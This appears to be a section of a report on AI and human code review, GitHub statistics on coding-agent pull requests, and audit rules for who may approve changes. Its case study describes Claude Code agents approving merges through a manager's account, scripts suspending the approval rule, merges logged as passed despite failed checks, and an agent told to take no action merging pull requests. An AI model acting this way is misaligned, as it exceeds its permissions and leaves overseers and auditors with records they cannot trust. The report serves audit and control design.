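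OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. OpenAI found that the reviewer caught more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code. Pull request authors also changed their code after 53 percent of comments on human-written pull requests, compared with 46 percent on Codex-written ones. Both gaps could arise because the model misses the same kinds of bugs when reviewing as when writing, or because Codex may already have removed the easy bugs from its own code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far.

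**Review by a model from a different provider** has some support. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who writes as paddo (2026) looked at 51 cases in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed a change after Claude had. In 29 of them, the second model found at least one serious bug. One such bug made the system count a refund twice after a payment timed out.

These 51 reviews are one developer's selected sample, and 12 of the 29 came from a single large pull request. Claude had reviewed at medium effort, and some of the code changed between the two reviews. Claude itself also decided which of the new findings were real, and rejected about one in four. The log has no comparison with a second review by Claude, so any second review might have found some of the bugs. Still, another provider's review costs little, and a team can easily try it on its own past incidents.

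A proper test would start with flawed changes written by one model. Researchers would give each change to four reviewers: the same model with the original conversation, the same model without it, another model from the same provider, and a model from a different provider. They would spend the same amount on each reviewer and count how many of the flaws it caught.

### How human reviewers compare

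These error rates look poor compared with those of a careful expert who has plenty of time, but many code reviews don't get that kind of attention. Vercel, for example, had long waits and hasty approvals. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose 91 percent in teams that used AI heavily. More code and slower reviews lengthen the queues, which pressures reviewers to hurry.

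Human reviewers also disagree with each other. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches. They rated most of these patches as nearly ready, so many rejections were probably about details or taste, and they worked without the usual automated checks. Even so, a model whose decisions differ from a human reviewer's on a third of changes may be no less consistent than a second human reviewer.

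Most of the AI-written patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of those, even after allowing for this disagreement. The reasons ranged from poor style to code that did not solve the problem or broke something else. An approver that relies mainly on tests would therefore accept many changes that maintainers would send back. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, without the feedback a human author would normally get. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

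Neither Shen and colleagues nor Belozerov and colleagues gave human reviewers the same task as the models, so their results can't show whether people or models would miss fewer flaws. The closest comparison in the cases described earlier is Bono's phishing trial. Analysts working alone in that trial missed a slightly smaller share of malicious emails than Microsoft's agent did on larger internal samples. But the two results come from different sets of emails, and an email is much quicker to judge than a code change.

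### Approval without reading the change

A human reviewer's skill matters only for the changes they read. Suppose a reviewer catches 70 percent of the flaws in the changes they read, but reads only one change in five and approves the rest unread. They would catch 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 percent of all flaws. In Shen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort caught 53 percent of the wrong patches. The comparison is only an illustration, but it shows that an average model can catch more flaws than a good reviewer who reads few of the changes.

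Approving a change without reading it still has some use. The colleague may notice from the title that the change is due to go live during the shop's biggest sale, or that its author left the company last month. Someone who has taken over one developer's account also still needs a second person to approve the change. But this is weak protection if that person approves anything with a plausible title, as the people who merged the malicious axios updates probably did.

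An approval given without reading the change can also do harm if others rely on it. An author may test a change less carefully because a colleague will review it, while the colleague assumes that the author and the AI reviewer have already found any problems. Removing that approval would at least make it clear that the automated checks are the only ones.

Auto-review asks the user about three actions instead of 720, which could leave them more attention for each request. But fewer requests don't guarantee closer reading. Vercel cut its reviewers' workload by more than half, yet hasty approvals of high-risk changes barely declined.

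A team can test its human reviewers by planting harmless faults in a sample of pull requests, with safeguards that keep the faults from reaching customers, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the AI reviewer checks the same pull requests, the team can compare the results and see which faults both miss.

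## Who approved the change: public logs and audit rules

A team can compare its human and AI reviewers only if it knows which of them approved each change. GitHub records which account approved or merged a change, but a person, a script or an AI agent may have been using that account. This makes public statistics on unreviewed changes hard to interpret and complicates audits for companies that have to show who approved each change.

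### What public GitHub data show

Most of the published figures come from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. Its most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents in popular repositories, and OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65 percent of them. Chung and Hassan (2026) report in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that about 92 percent of the pull requests they studied date from April to September 2025. The figures therefore describe an early period and mostly one agent.

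When an agent's pull request is merged, the account that submitted it usually does the merging. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared the 33,596 agent pull requests with 6,618 written by people. Among those that were merged, the submitter's account did the merging in 77.5 percent of agent cases and 57.6 percent of human cases. These figures don't show whether a colleague reviewed the change first.

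Most pull requests by coding agents involve only one developer. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined 25,264 merged or closed pull requests by Codex, Copilot and Claude Code from May to July 2025. In 78.9 percent, the study classed one person as both the only reviewer and the only human who had added code, although the count it reports, 19,488, works out to 77.1 percent. In another 9.8 percent, one person reviewed the change and no human added code.

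In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida reports that projects merged 81.2 percent of the changes with a single reviewer and 80.3 percent of those that involved several people. A merged change can still be faulty, so the similar rates don't show that one reviewer is enough.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no review comments by people or AI tools on 61.4 percent of the 33,596 agent pull requests. The other 12,975 had comments only from AI in 58.8 percent of cases, only from people in 10.1 percent and from both in 31.1 percent. People therefore left review comments on about 16 percent of all the agent pull requests.

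In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, people took part in the review of 30.1 percent of agent changes and 30.8 percent of human ones. The low overall rate of human review for agent changes seems to come largely from projects that record few reviews of any kind. About a quarter of people's comments on agent changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on human changes.

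Agents rarely appear as approvers. Chung and Hassan classified the approver of each merged change by the account that merged it. Among 29,585 finished pull requests, they found 54 merged by bot accounts, or 0.24 percent of all merged pull requests.

More recent data suggest that review of agent code has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full pull request histories of a sample of public repositories. The share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 towards the human rate of about 14 percent by early 2026. But for 40.1 percent of agent changes, the developer who started the agent was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human changes was 21.5 percent.

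Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, reports lower review rates because it uses a stricter definition. Its *Methodology* counts a merged change as human-reviewed only if the pull request has a reviewer who is neither the author nor a bot. The headline rate covers repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least 10 stars. The table combines figures from two versions of Amplifying's *Autonomy* and from its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). The last column gives the range of true rates compatible with each sample, calculated with the formula used for Vercel's reverts.

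| Period in 2026 | Merged agent changes | Human-reviewed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May to 5 June | 230 | 55.7% | 49–62% |
| 16 July to 14 August | 268 | 45.5% | 40–51% |
| 30 July to 28 August | 268 | 44% | 38–50% |

The last two periods overlap by about half, so they aren't independent measurements. The drop since May may also reflect a change in which agents were included. Amplifying samples up to 120 changes per agent, regardless of how many the agent produces, and review rates vary widely between agents. In the July sample, a person had reviewed 79.5 percent of Copilot's changes and 32 percent of Codex's. The report that gives the 44 percent figure also states that a person still reviews most merged agent work, which the figure contradicts.

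### Why these figures do not conflict

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks Codex to show 30 search results instead of 20. Codex opens the pull request through her account, and an AI reviewer comments on it. She reads the change, writes nothing and merges it. The studies would count this change differently.

| Study | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Yoshioka and colleagues | Merged by its submitter |
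| Raida and Hou | One developer did everything |
| Duma and colleagues | Reviewed only by AI |
| Chung and Hassan | Approved by a human |
| Amplifying | No human reviewer |

Public logs can't prove that a developer read the code. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment, so some of the 61.4 percent without a recorded review may have been read. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that projects merged 9.6 percent of agent pull requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 percent of human ones. Two minutes is too short for a careful review of anything but a tiny change, though a developer may have read the code in the agent's own window before the pull request was opened.

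When a bot account merges a change, a person may still have made the decision. In 33 of Chung and Hassan's 54 cases, a person had reviewed the change before the bot merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have switched on auto-merge.

The opposite error, counting an agent's action as a human's, is harder to detect because an agent that works through a developer's account looks like the developer. Chung and Hassan classed at least 95.6 percent of the pull requests from OpenAI's agent and Claude Code as started by a human, although their dataset consists of agent pull requests. They also treat the 21 unexplained merges as an upper limit on merges that an agent decided alone. That limit is too low if agents merged other changes through people's accounts, because those merges would count as human.

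Raida and Hou's figure of 78.9 percent has a similar weakness. Duma and colleagues found traces of human review on only 5,350 changes in the wider collection. Even if all of these were in Raida and Hou's sample, they would make up only 21 percent of it. Raida and Hou's method therefore probably counts people who only merged or closed a change as reviewers. It may also attribute an agent's unmarked code to the developer whose account the agent used.

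*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) supports this reading. It manually examined 364 merged agent changes and found that reviewers had added code to only 28 (7.7 percent). In 79.1 percent, there was no visible exchange of feedback and no code from a reviewer. Raida and Hou's result is therefore good evidence that a second person seldom takes part, but weak evidence that the first person reads and corrects the code.

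Agarwal and colleagues found that agent changes get independent review more often than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if that developer counts as the author.

### How agents approved changes through a manager's account

Researchers need more than GitHub's records to find out who made a decision. For *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) had access to the agents' transcripts. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software. He and two engineers work with Claude Code agents, which have no GitHub accounts of their own and use those of the three people. The study covers the 786 pull requests they merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. The company was then preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data.

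The company's rule required an approval from an account other than the author's and a passing run of one named CI check. Manji wrote a test that uses GitHub's records to verify each merge, without relying on branch protection having worked. A merge passes if it meets both conditions:

1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the final version of the change. The approval is that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody has dismissed it.
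2. The latest run of the required check that started before the merge used the same version, finished before the merge and succeeded.

Suppose a colleague approves the shop's longer search page at noon, an agent adds more code at 12:05 and the merge happens at 12:10. The change fails the first condition because the approval was for an older version. If the check on the new code finishes at 12:12, after the merge, the change also fails the second condition, even if the check passes.

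The table leaves out updates by dependency bots. "Main" is the shared branch that feeds the product.

| Period | Merges | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September: administrators could bypass the rule | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October: administrators sometimes switched it off | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October: rule always on, merges into main | 263 | 263 (100%) |

An auditor who saw only the last row would conclude that the control worked. Manji then searched about 2,240 saved transcripts for commands that approve or merge a pull request, including direct commands, calls to GitHub's API and the team's own scripts. He matched each command to a GitHub event within the next ten minutes, or four hours for scripts that wait for checks to finish. A manual check of 30 matches found one error.

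Between 28 September and the end of the study, an agent submitted all 86 approvals from Manji's account, not counting approvals of pull requests opened by bots. An agent's approval from this account was the only valid one on 71 of the 263 merges in the last row (27 percent). Markers in 57 of those 71 changes show that an agent also worked on the code. GitHub recorded them as changes by an engineer, approved by the technical lead.

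A person may have made the decision in some of these 71 cases. Manji sometimes decided himself and had an agent pass on the approval, and at other times he left the decision to an agent. He didn't record which he had done in each case, so nobody can now tell them apart.

The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer told him that agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, and the engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides. A person takes part in these approvals but may miss whatever the agents missed.

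### Agents that could change their own controls

Manji's account also had administrator rights, so the agents could switch off the approval rule they worked under. On 29 September, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, scripts repeatedly suspended the rule for one merge at a time under a recorded emergency procedure.

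The rule was off on 1 October, so the only remaining safeguard was a script, which read a summary status instead of the result of the required check. The script merged four changes and logged them as having passed. Three had failed the required check, and for the fourth, no run of the check had started before the merge.

On 14 October an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. They went into working branches that the rule did not cover, and six of the merges relied on approvals of older versions. The rule did protect the main branch in this case, so an engineer had to approve the combined change again, and the check passed before the change was merged.

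Written instructions did little to restrain the agents. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team wrote down 45 corrections for its agents but backed only three with a technical control.

Manji argues that none of these weaknesses is new, since people also share passwords and write faulty scripts. Agents exploited them more often and faster. This seems right, and it means a company can't treat agents as a problem separate from its ordinary account security.

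The study covers one company, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and surveyed two engineers he manages. The transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the search, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27 percent figure therefore can't be generalized to other companies.

The most important finding is that GitHub's record looked the same whether Manji or an agent had made the decision. One well-documented case is enough to show that this can happen, so the finding doesn't depend on that percentage. Manji also had little to gain from exposing a weakness in his own audit evidence.

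### Whether an agent can be the second party

Audit and security rules differ in how clearly they require a second human. The strictest wording comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software against tampering. According to Manji, a working draft calls for "two trusted persons" to agree to changes to protected branches. Read literally, this means neither can be an agent, so a change written by an agent would still need the agreement of two people, such as the developer who requested it and a colleague.

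PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, would cover the online shop's payment code. Version 4 requires a company to review its custom software for vulnerabilities before release. If the review is manual, the reviewer has to be an individual other than the author, and management has to approve the result. An agent can't be that individual, but the rule applies only to manual review, which leaves room for automated tools to review the code. The standard's change control rules also require documented approval by authorised parties, so a company that lets an agent approve payment code would have to persuade its assessor that the agent counts as an authorised party.

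SOC 2 gives companies more discretion over how they approve changes. Its criterion for changes, CC8.1, calls for a company to authorise, test, approve and implement them in a controlled way, but Manji notes that it does not require review by two people. His company chose to use approvals from a second account as its evidence. An agent could therefore be the approver if the company describes its process that way and the auditor accepts it.

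Problems arise when the description an auditor receives doesn't match the practice. By the end of the study, 43 of Manji's 71 agent-submitted approvals had reached the live product, and he expects an auditor would mistake them for his own. He proposes disclosing them in the description, along with a record that a person with authority owned each decision. He also expects an auditor to judge emergency merges that someone approved afterwards, as happened in most cases, differently from those that no one ever approved.

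Vercel relies on the flexibility of such rules. Phamous and colleagues argue that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". In their view, a company has to authorise, document, test and approve changes consistently and in a way others can audit. They say the classifier improved this process, because 52 percent of earlier human approvals had no documentation, while every pull request now has a written risk assessment. They also review the classifier's accuracy and the revert rate every week.

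This is a reasonable reading of SOC 2, and Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance helped to design the system. But it goes too far as a claim about compliance frameworks in general, because SLSA refers to "persons" and PCI DSS has a rule for manual review. The written assessments are also weaker evidence than they look, because they record the approving model's own conclusions and the lines it quoted, not a check by somebody else. Vercel says it remained compliant throughout, but does not quote an auditor.

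The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) requires managers of companies listed in the US to assess every year whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. Companies usually apply change controls and separation of duties to the systems that produce their financial figures, but the act does not mention code review or specify who has to approve a software change. It therefore doesn't rule out an agent as the second party who approves a change. Managers would still have to show that the control is effective, and outside auditors may disagree. Meta avoids the question by keeping code covered by the act out of RADAR.

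### GitHub's limits on Copilot

GitHub doesn't let developers act as the second-party reviewer for work they gave to Copilot. However, an administrator can allow Copilot to fill that role for a developer's work.

The limit on the assigning developer closes a loophole that appears when an agent has its own account. If the only rule were that someone other than the author must approve a change, the agent would count as the author, and the developer who requested the change could approve and merge it without a colleague. A team that gives another company's agent its own account needs a similar limit.

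Neither limit helps if an agent uses a person's account. When one of Manji's agents approved a change through his login, GitHub had no reason to treat it differently from a person's approval. GitHub can require approval from someone other than the last person to push code. That setting might have blocked some of the 71 approvals, because Manji's account had also made the last push, but he has not tested this.

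### What a usable record contains

After an incident, the online shop would want to know who or what approved a change, what the approver examined and who is accountable for the change. The table shows a record that could provide this information if an agent had approved the longer search page.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | The shop's review agent, under its own account, with the session number |
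| Version approved | The identifier of the exact commit |
| Policy and model version | Approval policy 12 and the full name of the model |
| Evidence seen | The changed lines and one test run, but no data on database load |
| Accountable person | The head of engineering, who approved policy 12 |

The approving agent needs an account that no person uses, and no agent should be able to use a person's account. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub an agent with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Where a person has to approve, Manji and Anthropic both recommend requiring a code owner's approval, and Manji would list only people as code owners. Only people should be able to change branch protection.

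Code often changes after a reviewer has approved it. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed approvals on a quarter of the pull requests in Manji's study because the code had changed. An approval record needs to identify the approved version as well as the pull request, or readers can't tell whether the approval covered the code that customers received. Records of test results also need the version, along with the start and finish times and the outcome.

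The record of each approval should include the version of the model that reviewed the change. If a team later discovers that the model overlooks a certain database fault, it can find every change that version approved and check those again. The record should also identify the rules that applied at the time, for example by giving the version of the Claude Approvals policy file. It should include what each CI check contained, because a check can change while keeping the same name, as the required check at Bashi did when the team split it into several jobs.

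Recording a model's inputs lets a team tell whether the model misjudged the evidence or never had it. For example, a model that receives only the changed lines can't know that making a page longer will overload the database. Misjudgment may call for a better model, while missing evidence calls for giving the model more information. The security team can also check the recorded inputs later for prompt injection. The model's explanation is worth keeping too, but it can't replace the inputs, because it may leave out whatever misled the model.

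When a policy lets an agent approve low-risk changes, nobody decides on each one, so the record should name the person who approved the policy and can withdraw it. When the rules require a human decision, the person has to record it through a channel that the agent can't use, because the agent could otherwise enter a false approval in that person's name.

The company should also define what a human approval means. One engineer at Bashi approved two changes on the condition that a related error be fixed. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged before the error was fixed. A reviewer with a condition should request changes and approve only after the author has made them.

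Teams have to save these records before anyone needs them. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, and Manji's GitHub plan did not include API access to the organisation's audit log. He had to reconstruct past protection settings from the transcripts and the team's change log, but the change log was unreliable because it recorded the four changes of 1 October as passed. Checking the approvals takes less work. His test made roughly a thousand automated requests to GitHub for 786 pull requests, so a team could run it every night.

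Even a complete record can't show how closely a person read the code. Manji asked his two engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they had read and understood every changed line of the agents' pull requests. One answered 3 and the other 4, but GitHub recorded their approvals the same way.
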